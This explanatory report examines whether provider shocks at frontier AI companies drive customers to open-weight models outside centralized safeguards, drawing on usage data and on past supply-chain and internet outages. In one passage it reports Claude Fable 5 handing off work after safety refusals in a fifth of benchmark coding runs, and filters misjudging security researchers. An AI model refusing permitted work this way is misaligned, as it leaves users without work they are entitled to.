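# Does instability at a frontier AI provider push customers toward less controlled models?

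## The question, the terms and the data

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell access to the most capable AI models. These frontier providers mostly sell the use of closed models, which run on computers that the developer or a licensed cloud company controls. Customers send text in and get text back. Because every request passes through the service, the provider can apply the same protections, called centralized safeguards, to everyone. It filters requests, checks who holds an account, watches for misuse, bans abusers, and can patch or withdraw the model.

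Open-weight models lack that central point. Their developers publish the parameters, which are the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and no one can recall it. Journalists often call these models "open-source", but the term is slightly loose because the usual definition requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with such an account.

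Frontier AI providers sometimes go through a leadership crisis, tighten their rules or have to withdraw a model. These events might push customers toward models that nobody monitors or can recall. If so, a restriction meant to make AI safer could move work to models that the safeguards don't cover.

### A chain of four links

For that to happen, four things have to be true in a row.

1. A provider shock occurs: a sudden event makes a provider's service unavailable, more restricted or less dependable in customers' eyes.
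2. Customers change supplier because of the shock.
3. They end up with a less controlled model, which means that they use it under fewer centralized safeguards than the model it replaces, whatever its country or price.
4. The safeguards they lose would have done some good.

A hypothetical car insurer has clerks who use a closed model to summarize accident claims. In June the provider withdraws its best model, and by September the insurer is running an open-weight model on its own servers. This sequence alone doesn't show that the withdrawal caused the switch, or that the switch increased the risk of misuse. The clerks may have been using an older model from the same provider that stayed available throughout. Or the withdrawal may have affected them, but the finance director had already approved the switch in April to save money. In another version, the insurer leaves because of the withdrawal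 but moves to a rival's closed model, which has its own filters and monitoring. Even if the withdrawal did push the insurer to the open-weight model, losing the provider's filters against malware and weapons requests changes little, because the clerks only typed in accident reports and the filters had never blocked anything. The loss would matter more if the insurer put the same model behind a public chat window.

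The links multiply. Say, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 customers leave after a withdrawal, that 20 of the 30 would otherwise have stayed, that 5 of the 20 choose a less controlled model, and that the old safeguards were doing useful work for 1 of the 5. A headline could truthfully report that three in ten customers left, while the loss of protection that matters is one in a hundred. (That one may still be important, if it is somebody the provider's monitoring was about to catch.)

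### Three kinds of shock

Turmoil in a company's leadership or governance usually leaves the service running. Such turmoil can be sudden, as when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. It can also be slower. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) lists a series of departures from OpenAI in 2026, including those of the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. A customer who leaves over such news is guessing how dependable the provider will be next year, and that guess is hard to separate from the customer's other reasons for leaving.

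A provider's self-imposed safety restrictions affect particular requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passes some work to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, after a safety refusal. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) notes that this happened in one in five runs on a benchmark of hard programming tasks. The customers with the most reason to leave are therefore those whose work the safeguards keep blocking. Some are security researchers whom the filter has misjudged, but not all of them are. Few customers may move, but they are the ones for whom losing the safeguards is most likely to matter.

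Customers can also lose access to a model because of a government order or a commercial dispute. A US export control directive caused the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026, and a provider may cut off a firm that a competitor has just bought. Everyone affected loses the model at once, regardless of their preferences. These events are the most useful to researchers because they come close to natural experiments, in which an event imposed from outside lets researchers compare the people it affected with similar people it did not.

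Some cases are hard to classify as either a provider's choice or an imposed restriction. Shortly after the government moved against Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to let it approve every customer for GPT-5.6, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026). How to classify this agreement depends on how free OpenAI was to refuse.

### Where the work can go

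Customers who lose a model, or lose faith in it, have roughly five places to take their work. From most to least controlled, these are:

1. A weaker model from the same provider. The provider's safeguards stay in place.
2. A rival's closed model. The rules may be looser or stricter, but a company still monitors use and can withdraw the model.
3. An open-weight model on someone else's servers. The host can watch traffic and close accounts, though it cannot stop a customer from taking the same model to another host.
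4. An open-weight model on the customer's own servers. No outside company handles the requests or can cut them off.
5. An altered copy. The customer trains the downloaded model further, which can also change what it refuses to do.

An industry has grown up around the hosts. In Ramp's *Inside the rapidly growing, and surprisingly narrow, AI infrastructure market* (2026), hosting and serving means running a model and making it available for other software to call. A model-serving platform is a company that gives access to many models, often open-weight ones, through one account.

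Companies already make altered copies for ordinary commercial work. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used it for document-review tasks that Claude used to handle. The legal software firm Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. In Nolan's account, the attractions were lower cost and better results on legal work, and a provider shock played no part in either case.

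The order is not strict, because where a model runs is separate from whether someone has modified it. A modified copy on a host that monitors its customers may be under more control than an unmodified copy on a private server. A careful company can also add its own filters and logs.

A multi-vendor setup, in which a customer uses models from several providers at once or keeps some as standbys, has no fixed place on the list. Control falls only for the work that goes to a less controlled model, and only while it goes there. A bank that splits its work between Anthropic and OpenAI still sends all of it through a provider's centralized safeguards. If a customer switches to an open-weight standby for two hours during an outage, control falls only for those two hours. Mixing models is common. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined four popular coding and chat apps and found that the users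 of each spread their work over several models.

The switching cost is everything a customer must spend, do or give up to replace one model with another, including testing, rewriting and lost context. A company that has tested and connected a second model has already done much of this, so it can move work to that model quickly after the next shock.

### What would have happened anyway

Displacement is how much a provider shock increases the share of customers who move to less controlled models. It equals M₁ − M₀, where M₁ is the share who moved after the shock and M₀ is the share who would have moved in the same weeks without it. Researchers can calculate M₁ from suitable records, but they have to estimate M₀ because it is a counterfactual.

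Ignoring the trend before the Fable 5 suspension gives badly wrong answers about its effect. In the week that ended on November 22, 2026, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, handled more text on the platform OpenRouter than all other models combined for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The streak therefore began around the start of May, about six weeks before the suspension, so a chart that began in mid-June would make the suspension look like the cause.

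The usual remedy is a comparison group. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, assuming that both groups would have changed in the same way without the suspension. Hua was measuring productivity, but the same method works for changes of supplier, though it could understate displacement if news of the suspension also made some developers who had never used Fable 5 wary of closed models.

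Economists use a related measure, the diversion ratio, to describe where demand goes when a product becomes more expensive or unavailable. Fradkin looked for early evidence of such shifts in model releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of potential competitors such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not visibly change. This hints that customers treat models from the same family as the closest substitutes, though releasing a new model is different from withdrawing an old one.

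### Three sources of data

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers reach hundreds of models through one standard connection and can name fallbacks in case one fails. It measures usage in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write and that providers bill by. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, from December 2025 through November 2026. Over that year open-weight models rose from 31% of weekly tokens to 78%, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Part of this gap comes from price, and part comes from agents, which are programs that call a model many times to finish one task and repeatedly reprocess their own work. In October the average request from an agent carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person, so token shares give great weight to a few programs that run constantly.

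OpenRouter's users are also unusual. They can switch suppliers just by changing a model's name in a request, and Fradkin found that they lean toward programming and role-play with invented characters. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, excludes enterprise use, locally hosted models and closed internal systems, so a company that moves work to its own servers drops out of the data. A shock can also distort the sample. Fradkin's before-and-after comparisons assume that the event doesn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away, but a customer who has just lost access to a model may well open an account there to find another.

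The open-weight share of tokens also rose on other gateways, though the levels differed. On the gateway run by the software company Vercel, it rose from 28.4% on June 24, 2026 to 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. At the data company Databricks, it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). Le Monde Informatique reported in *IA en entreprise* (2026) that Databricks' figures come from more than 10,000 organizations.

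Ramp (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, on payments by more than 85,000 US businesses. It counts a firm as a customer of an AI vendor in any month in which the firm paid that vendor anything. This method can detect a firm that stops paying OpenAI altogether, but not one that keeps a small subscription and moves most of its work elsewhere. The data also exclude free tools and employees' personal accounts, and Ramp (2025) acknowledges that its customers may be more willing than most businesses to adopt AI.

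Ramp uses the share of AI-buying firms that pay a model-serving platform as a proxy for open-weight use. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp puts that share at 6.4% and says true open-weight use is probably lower, because the platforms also sell closed models. The proxy may also miss some open-weight use, since a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays no platform. Ramp also has token counts for a smaller group of firms, in which the open-weight developer DeepSeek had 0.2% of volume in late October. These counts come from AI providers that the firms have connected to Ramp's software, and Ramp warns that the group is not representative.

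Public records on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, come closest to tracking the same person from one model to the next. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default adds a line naming the model to the changes it helps write. Users can remove the line, and it is often missing from the description of the proposed change, which is the text Hua searched. In a check of 1,219 accepted changes whose underlying records named a Claude model, only 1.0% also named it in the description. Among developers who had used Fable 5, the share of proposed changes with any Claude line was 16.5% in the model's first three days and 6.7% during the suspension. The share was also 6.7% before the release, so the drop may only be a return to habit. For the remaining changes, nobody can tell whether an agent wrote the code, or which one, so a developer who switched to an unlabeled open-weight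 model can't be distinguished from one who went back to writing code by hand.

### Two readings of the same year

One reading is that shocks drive firms to models nobody can switch off, because customers discover how much they depend on a supplier only when it fails them, and they remember it. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, told Hürriyet Daily News that he first realized how much he relied on Fable 5 when he lost it, and that the episode was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. At around the same time, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the leaders on several benchmarks. The newspaper also reported that the combined OpenRouter share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. That drop supports this reading less than it appears to, because nearly all of the period came before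 the government's order on June 12. Mengad's testimony is better evidence, since founders know their own reasons, but it shows that he was interested in open models, not that he switched to them.

Firms may instead be adding cheap models without leaving the frontier providers. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), 96.4% of the firms that used model-serving platforms in June also used OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee that month, compared with $10.59 for all firms that bought AI. The frontier providers did not lose customers in the months that followed, either. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put Anthropic at 44.8% of businesses in October, up 1.1 points in a month, and OpenAI at 40.6%, unchanged. But these figures count customers, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies'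 revenue. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that first-time buyers still chose American providers while advanced spenders were putting more money into open models. If those few firms moved most of their work elsewhere but kept their subscriptions, the number of paying customers would hardly change.

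## Supply-chain disruptions before AI, 2010 to 2022: who changed supplier and who returned

Firms lost suppliers to storms, earthquakes, lockdowns and trade disputes long before they bought AI models. Their experience is only a loose guide to AI, because machine parts and language models have little in common. But economists who study physical supply can examine shocks that clearly came from outside, and can use groups of unaffected firms to see what customers would have done anyway. The AI evidence mostly lacks both.

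### Storms and an earthquake

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 US disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each did more than $1 billion of damage. They matched suppliers with customers using disclosures from listed American companies, which must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. They then compared sales growth between firms that had a supplier in a disaster county and firms that didn't. They left out suppliers and customers based within 300 miles of each other, because the same disaster could have hit both.

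Customers of a disrupted supplier lost 2 to 3 percentage points of sales growth, compared with average growth of about 10%. That is a large loss given that these suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' cost of goods sold. The customers' sales did not jump later, as they would have if their own buyers had only postponed orders.

Losing a supplier should hardly matter to a firm that can easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Barrot and Sauvagnat tested this by sorting suppliers by input specificity, or how hard their product is to replace. One measure was whether a supplier's industry makes differentiated goods or standard, exchange-traded ones. Customers lost 5.0 percentage points of growth when a disaster hit a supplier of differentiated goods, compared with 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when it hit a supplier of standard goods. The gap was smaller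 when specificity was measured by research spending or patents. Customers then lost roughly 4 points if the supplier's product was hard to replace and 2 if it was not.

The usual explanation is that a firm that buys sheet steel can buy from another mill, while a firm that buys a patented valve has to wait for it. Barrot and Sauvagnat found lost sales consistent with this, but did not observe which customers switched supplier or how long they waited. A customer that spent six months finding a new valve maker would also have lost sales.

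They also found that sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at the customers' other suppliers, which the disaster had not hit. A carmaker that can't get one part needs fewer of all the other parts. So when a supplier fails, some of its lost business doesn't go to another supplier, because the customer produces less. The same could happen with AI, since a developer who loses a model may go back to writing code by hand.

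Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied a single, much larger shock, the earthquake and tsunami that struck northeast Japan in March 2011. Their data covered about 750,000 firms and who traded with whom. The control group was firms at least five supply-chain links away from any firm in the disaster area. They dropped every firm with headquarters in the four worst-hit prefectures to avoid counting direct damage. Over the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at direct customers of disaster-area firms than in the control group, and 2.8 points lower at customers of those customers. The gap for direct customers shrank to 2.3 points when they included only firms with a single plant, whose location they could be sure of.

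The two studies differ on how easily firms can replace one supplier's goods with another's. The American losses fit a model in which customers can hardly do this. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the inputs of different Japanese firms were weak substitutes, so customers could make up part of a shortfall elsewhere. The difference may be partly because the Japanese data are annual and the American data are quarterly, and a year gives a buyer longer to find another supplier. The working paper that preceded the Japanese article, *Supply Chain Disruptions*, also reported that firms with trading partners in the affected areas tended to form new trading relationships. This suggests that some firms switched, although the new partners may have been additions and not replacements.

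### Indian firms in the pandemic

Researchers need records of individual purchases to see which customers left a supplier and which came back. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Khanna, Morales and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) uses such records from the tax authority of a large Indian state, which requires an electronic bill for every shipment worth more than about $700. The records cover April 2018 to October 2020. In March 2020 India locked down without warning and sorted its districts into red, orange and green zones, with the strictest rules in the red ones. The paper compares firms in the same industry and district, with similar customers, whose suppliers happened to be in different zones.

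Before the pandemic, the average firm stopped buying from about 31% of its suppliers from one three-month period to the next. The lockdown had a smaller but clear effect on this separation rate, which was 15.4 percentage points higher for firms whose suppliers were all in strict zones than for firms whose suppliers were all in mild zones. For a firm whose exposure to the lockdown was one standard deviation above average, the rate rose by 5 percentage points and purchases of inputs fell by up to 34%.

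Most of that fall came from relationships that ended, including those of firms that stopped buying altogether. Purchases from suppliers firms kept using fell by only about 6%. Firms that lost suppliers also had trouble finding new ones.

The lockdowns ended within about three months, but the higher separation rates lasted through the rest of 2020. Some buyers returned to their old suppliers, while new suppliers came in at a similar rate. Khanna and colleagues conclude that affected firms did not fully return soon after the shock. They suggest that buyers may have come to see suppliers that had been locked down as a continuing risk, because nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. The data stop seven months after the lockdown began, which is too soon to call any break permanent.

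Where buyers went matters here at least as much as how many left. Among firms that kept trading throughout, those more exposed shifted toward suppliers that were about 7% larger, better connected and closer to home. The prices they paid barely changed. None of this measures quality directly, but buyers don't appear to have moved to obscure suppliers.

Specificity had a more complicated effect in India than in the United States. Firms that bought more differentiated goods kept more of their suppliers, and their net loss of suppliers, after counting new ones, was up to 3.4 points lower. Firms were quicker to drop suppliers when many alternatives were available or they already had several sources for the same product. The October 2026 revision of *Supply Chain Resilience* still reports that buyers of complex inputs, or of inputs with few available suppliers, were less likely to break links.

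So the Indian records support the idea that customers stay with a supplier who is hard to replace. They seem to contradict the American results on how much staying harms customers, because Indian buyers of complex goods suffered smaller disruptions, while American customers of specific suppliers suffered larger ones. Khanna and colleagues think these Indian firms had probably invested in their supplier relationships beforehand, but they have no data on this. The two teams also measured different things. Barrot and Sauvagnat classified the supplier that the disaster hit, while Khanna and colleagues classified everything the customer bought.

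### Deliberate cut-offs

When a government blocks a sale, it chooses which customer to cut off, may set no end date and can do it again. That buyer has more reason to build a permanent alternative than one whose supplier was flooded, since a flood disrupts supply regardless of who the customer is and the supplier wants to reopen. Restrictions on AI models are more like a government block than a flood.

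China's restrictions on rare earth exports are the best-known case from the start of the period. Manufacturers use these metals in magnets, electronics and weapons, and in 2010 China mined more than 90% of the world's supply. That year it cut its export quotas by about 40%. In September, during a dispute over Japan's detention of a Chinese fishing captain, Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped. Prices rose steeply until 2011. Some manufacturers redesigned products to use less of the metals, and Japan helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas. Smugglers also took rare earths out of China from unlicensed mines. This smuggling began before the quota cut and nobody knows its exact size, but it gave foreign buyers a less regulated source.

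Prices then fell, and much of the urgency disappeared. Molycorp, which had restarted a mine in California, filed for bankruptcy in 2015. China abolished the quotas the same year, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and was still the dominant producer. Lynas survived, so Japan kept an alternative. This history has no control group, and demand was changing for other reasons, so it is weaker evidence than the Indian or Japanese studies. Still, buyers went on using Chinese supply once it was cheap and available again, despite the earlier restrictions.

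US export controls provide better data. American firms need a license to supply certain goods to foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department usually refuses one. It added the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, and later the chipmaker SMIC. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) took American firms that had been supplying Chinese organizations added to the list and compared them with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

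The American suppliers stopped selling to the targets, as the government intended. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers who were not on any list, and less likely to take on new ones. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that those customers would pass the technology on to the targets, which would break the rules. An AI provider that is unsure what an order allows might likewise shut out more customers than it has to.

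The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced this business over three years, either with customers at home or in other countries. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain, a total loss of $130 billion, and they cut jobs. In a later version of the paper, *Securing Technological Leadership*, Crosignani and colleagues write that the suppliers struggled to find other customers even in politically aligned regions.

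The Chinese targets had more success. They found new Chinese suppliers, and revenues and profits rose at their existing suppliers outside the United States. The researchers think this happened because the targets bought more from firms that the controls did not cover. Their example is the Dutch company ASML, which sold China more of its chipmaking machines until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted those sales several years later.

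It is hard to tell whether the targets ended up with worse products, because a count of suppliers doesn't measure chip quality. ASML's machines were certainly not second-rate. But Washington had less control over the replacement suppliers, and in that respect the switch resembles a move to a less controlled model. The targets also had government help that most AI customers would not. Crosignani and colleagues cite research showing that China used subsidies to increase domestic innovation after the controls, so some of the shift may have come from industrial policy that was already under way.

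These firms also had little chance to return to their old suppliers. A committee of US government departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. The export controls are therefore good evidence that targeted buyers find other sources, but almost no evidence on whether they would return if they were allowed to.

### How far this carries over to AI models

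The most obvious difference is that AI customers can switch faster. A manufacturer may need months to approve a new part, while a developer with simple work can test and adopt another model in days. Many AI customers also use several models already, and the Indian firms that dropped suppliers most readily were those with several sources for one product. More AI customers should therefore switch after a shock than the factory studies suggest. But the effort of rebuilding a relationship may have been part of what kept Indian buyers from returning, and a developer who switched by editing one line of code can return just as easily.

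A customer can't stockpile a model's future answers. In the American data, customers of suppliers with large inventories felt the disaster about a quarter later than customers of suppliers with small ones. AI customers have no such delay, which gives them a reason to arrange a standby in advance. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that disasters in places that had often been hit before did less damage to customers, perhaps because firms there had prepared. Repeated shocks at AI providers might also disrupt customers less each time, but only because more customers already had a second model connected.

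Customers who lose access to a new model can usually still use an older one from the same provider, which gives them a reason to stay. When a flood closes a valve maker, by contrast, its customers can't get even last year's design. None of these supply studies examines customers who could fall back on a weaker product from the same supplier. The older model may be useless, though, to a team that built its product around what only the new model could do.

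Leadership crises are the least comparable to supply-chain disruptions because they rarely interrupt supply. Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest that their results might extend to strikes and management turnover, but they tested neither.

The supply studies are most useful for showing where customers go. Indian buyers could still reach other established suppliers and moved toward the larger ones. Huawei and the other targets had lost access to a whole country's technology, so they turned to suppliers outside its control. If AI customers behave in the same way, trouble at a single provider should mostly benefit its closed-model rivals. An order that bars a customer from every American frontier model would leave far fewer alternatives, many of them open-weight. The customer would also have less reason to return than the rare-earth buyers, who needed continued deliveries from mines, because it could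 keep using a downloaded model without further supply.

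## Internet and cloud outages, 2016 to 2025: who added a second provider

Websites are a better guide to how AI customers behave than manufacturers are, because websites can change some suppliers far more easily, often by editing a few settings. Anyone can also look up which company provides a site's domain name system (DNS) service. DNS turns a website's name, such as example.com, into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. If a site's DNS provider fails, most visitors can't reach the site, even when its own servers are working.

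### The attack on Dyn

On October 21, 2016, attackers flooded the servers of Dyn, a large DNS provider, with requests from hijacked cameras and other household devices. For several hours many people could not open Twitter, Netflix and other major sites. Few sites guarded against this kind of failure by listing servers from two DNS companies, so that one would still answer if the other failed.

*Evidence of Decreasing Internet Entropy* (Bates, Bowers and colleagues, 2018) tracks the 1,000 most visited US sites ending in .com, .net or .org, using a new list each month. The share with more than one DNS provider stayed between 7% and 9% for five years, then rose from 7.8% at the start of October 2016 to 10.6% a month later and 12.7% by May 2017. Among the top 100 sites, it rose from 14% in October 2016 to 22% in February 2017.

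Of the 52 sites that added a provider and stayed on the list, more than half had relied on Dyn alone. Sites that relied on a different single provider are a useful comparison, because their owners saw the same headlines but lost no visitors. At the time of the attack, 84 sites used only Dyn and roughly 800 used only one other provider. More than half of 52 is at least 27, so about a third or more of the Dyn group added a provider, compared with around 3% of the others at most. These figures are rough because sites moved on and off the list, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

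The reaction was also brief. In *Internet Entropy*, Bowers and Zittrain (2021) extended the data to July 2018 and found that the use of second providers had "more or less flatlined" after the first few months.

Most smaller sites changed nothing. Haq, claffy and colleagues (2022), in *No Time for Downtime*, tracked about 106,000 domains that had used Dyn the day before the attack. About 89,000 of them relied on Dyn alone, and more than 85,000 of those made no change in the next 20 days. Across the whole sample, 1,361 domains added a provider and 1,836 left Dyn, together 3%. The researchers stopped at 20 days because news then broke that Oracle was buying Dyn, which gave customers another reason to move. They had no comparison group, so even the 3% includes some sites that would have changed anyway.

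Popular sites reacted more often. Among Dyn customers, 14.3% of those in the world's top million sites reacted, compared with 42.9% of those in the top 100, though the top-100 group contained only a few sites. News sites had nearly nine times the baseline odds of reacting. The likely reason is that a busy site loses more money from each hour offline and can more easily afford a second contract.

Haq and colleagues also used safety ratings from the security company McAfee. About 9% of the domains rated medium or high risk, which include sites spreading malware, added a second provider, compared with 1% of low-risk domains. People running harmful services apparently value a backup too, but they wanted uptime rather than an escape from supervision. Most of the risky sites that left Dyn soon came back, whereas 71.4% of the low-risk sites that left had not returned when the 20 days ended.

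Large sites that looked for a second provider mostly hired another outside company. More than two-thirds of the Dyn-only sites that Bates and colleagues saw diversify chose Amazon or NSOne, a younger DNS specialist. Twitter instead set up its own servers alongside Dyn's. Before the attack, sites with two providers had usually combined their own servers with an outside company's, but by May 2017, 62.4% of sites with two providers used only outside companies.

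### Dependence by 2020

Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, compared the same 87,348 popular sites in 2016 and 2020. They called a site critically dependent if the failure of one outside DNS provider would make it unreachable. The share of critically dependent sites rose by 4.7 percentage points.

The rise came from outsourcing rather than from sites dropping their backups. While 10.7% of sites stopped running their own DNS and handed it to a single company, 6.0% did the reverse. Only 0.5% of sites gave up a second provider, and another 0.5% gained one. The first snapshot dates from just after the attack, so it already includes the early rush to diversify. The study therefore fits with the earlier ones. Some large sites changed their arrangements within weeks, and then the general trend toward cheap, convenient outside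 services continued.

Dyn's share of the top 100,000 sites fell from 2% to 0.6%, though Oracle's takeover may explain part of the drop. By 2020 the biggest provider was Cloudflare, and 23% of the sites critically depended on it. Cloudflare protected sites from attacks like the one on Dyn by routing all their DNS traffic through its own network, so it did not let them list a second provider. Many sites had in effect responded to the danger of attacks by choosing a stronger single provider. Using a single provider remained normal in at least one later sample. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) found that 92% of the general domains in its Australian sample had only one DNS provider.

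Backups were more common for content delivery networks, which store copies of a site close to its visitors. Among the top 100 sites, 9% gained a second network between 2016 and 2020 and 3% lost one. Kashaf and colleagues point out that a site can use several networks through a broker, without each network's cooperation. Model-serving platforms do a similar job for AI customers, which should make a second model easier to add than a second DNS provider was.

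### CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare

Three later outages disrupted far more people, but there is less evidence of what customers did afterwards, because no public directory lists most companies' cloud and security suppliers.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Two months later, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and the trade association Bitkom published a survey of affected organizations. About 4% said they had dropped security products, and another 6% said they planned to. By CrowdStrike's own accounts, customers worth about 3% of its recurring revenue left in the year to October 2024, hardly more than before the failure. That figure probably understates how many wanted to leave, since many had long contracts and CrowdStrike offered affected customers extra products.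 Adding a second security product as a backup is also awkward, because two security programs on one computer tend to interfere with each other.

The Amazon outage of October 20, 2025 also began with DNS. Two automated processes at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia clashed and left an empty address record for a database service that many others relied on. Snapchat, Signal and many other services failed, some for much of the day. Commentators called for companies to spread their work over several clouds, and about six weeks later Amazon and Google announced a faster private link between their clouds. Yet Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 24% in the quarter of the outage, compared with 20% in the quarter before. This rules out a mass departure, but doesn't show how many customers bought a standby elsewhere.

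Cloudflare failed on November 18, 2025, when an oversized configuration file crashed the software that handles its traffic. Some customers kept their sites online by routing visitors around Cloudflare. This also removed the filter that had been blocking attacks on those sites, as the security journalist Brian Krebs reported. This is the closest parallel among outages before 2026 to a customer moving to a less controlled model, because the customers wanted uptime and lost protection as a side effect. The bypass lasted only hours, however, and many customers could not use it because Cloudflare also ran their DNS or because they could not reach its control panel.

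None of this evidence measures how often customers carry out a threat to leave, but a study of Reddit users does. Reddit forced several independent mobile apps to close in July 2023, after loud protests from their users. Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, found that 45% of the app users who had openly threatened to leave did so, compared with 22% of the apps' users overall. Total activity on Reddit did not noticeably change. These percentages don't transfer to corporate customers, who have contracts and budgets to consider, but they are a reason to give less weight to what companies say in the week after an outage.

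### Why most customers stay

A backup provider costs money all year but is useful for only a few hours. Bates and colleagues note that large DNS providers were generally available at least 99.9% of the time, which means up to about 43 minutes of downtime a month. A small business could reasonably decide to accept that much downtime.

Adding a second provider is also technically difficult. Two DNS providers must hold identical records, and when *The Guardian* added Amazon as a second provider after the attack, its developers had to write their own code to keep the two in sync. A faulty copy of the records could itself take the site down. Moving a whole application between clouds is harder still, because each cloud has its own databases and tools, and a team that knows Amazon's may have nobody on call who can run Google's.

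Cloud providers also charge for data that leaves their networks, at list prices of up to about nine cents a gigabyte in the United States. Google, Amazon and Microsoft began waiving these fees in 2024 for customers who were leaving, but the waivers generally did not cover the constant updates needed to keep a live copy of a company's data on a second cloud.

Fear of blame can also discourage managers from adding a second provider. When a market leader fails, its customers' competitors are often offline too, and the public blames the provider. Bates and colleagues quote the old saying that "Nobody ever got fired for buying IBM." A manager who builds an unusual two-provider system gets little credit if it works and may have to explain the failure alone if it breaks.

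Several of these reasons are weaker for AI. A typical text request is tiny, so transfer charges barely matter, and switching models is often quick. The blame argument probably still holds, at least when several companies' assistants fail together.

### Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI services fail often. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published on their status pages up to August 2024. The table shows its results alongside the uptime that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for the 90 days to early September 2026, as collected in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The API is the connection customers' software uses to call a model.

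| Service | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents | Average availability to August 2024 | Uptime over 90 days in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.32 hours | 2.04 days | 99.66% | 99.64% |
| OpenAI API | 1.23 hours | 1.99 days | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| Claude | 0.93 hours | 1.74 days | 99.84% | 99.4% |
| Anthropic API | 0.77 hours | 2.09 days | 99.92% | 99.5% |

Most incidents were short, and many did not make the service unavailable. The availability figures from 2024 count a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 minutes, so they overstate the availability some users experienced. Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover. The finding on frequency depends on the average used. ChatGPT had the longer median time between incidents, but Claude had the longer mean, at 4.79 days to ChatGPT's 4.01.

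The researchers found no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested that customers could use one to back up another. Their counts leave a little room for doubt, because ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one (24%), compared with about 11% of all days. But seven is a small number, and both companies' incidents cluster on weekdays, which would produce some overlap by itself.

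The Cloudflare failure blocked many people from both ChatGPT and Claude because both used Cloudflare. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages within a few hours, while Google reported none for Gemini. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the companies identified no common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence. Customers choosing a standby provider have no good way to check which suppliers it shares with their main one.

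Evidence on what users do during an AI outage is mostly indirect. In the survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active chat users had 2.83 platforms each on average, and only 17.6% used just one. Most could therefore switch to another platform, but that doesn't show that they do when their usual assistant fails. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no evidence that Italian developers switched to the programming assistant GitHub Copilot on any large scale during a longer interruption, Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, though most of them would have had to pay for Copilot.

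### A second model is not a second copy

A company that picks a standby AI model for its uptime is also picking a set of safeguards, perhaps without considering them. AI models give different answers and refuse different requests, and their providers may monitor for misuse in different ways or not at all. Adding a second DNS provider doesn't raise this issue, because both providers return the same answers and visitors never notice which one replied.

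Advice on reliability can favor less controlled models. After the September failures, Notebookcheck argued that a second subscription helps only if the two services don't share a weak point, and that a model running on the user's own hardware is more dependable. The advice is sound for uptime, but no AI company monitors a model run this way.

Outages may move only a small amount of work to less controlled models. At 99.4% uptime, a customer who used an unmonitored standby only while Claude was down would be without Anthropic's safeguards for about 13 hours in 90 days. Ordinary outages could shift much more work only if the standby did well enough for the customer to keep using it afterwards. The Dyn studies don't show how likely this is, because a site owner has no reason to prefer one DNS provider's correct answer to another's.

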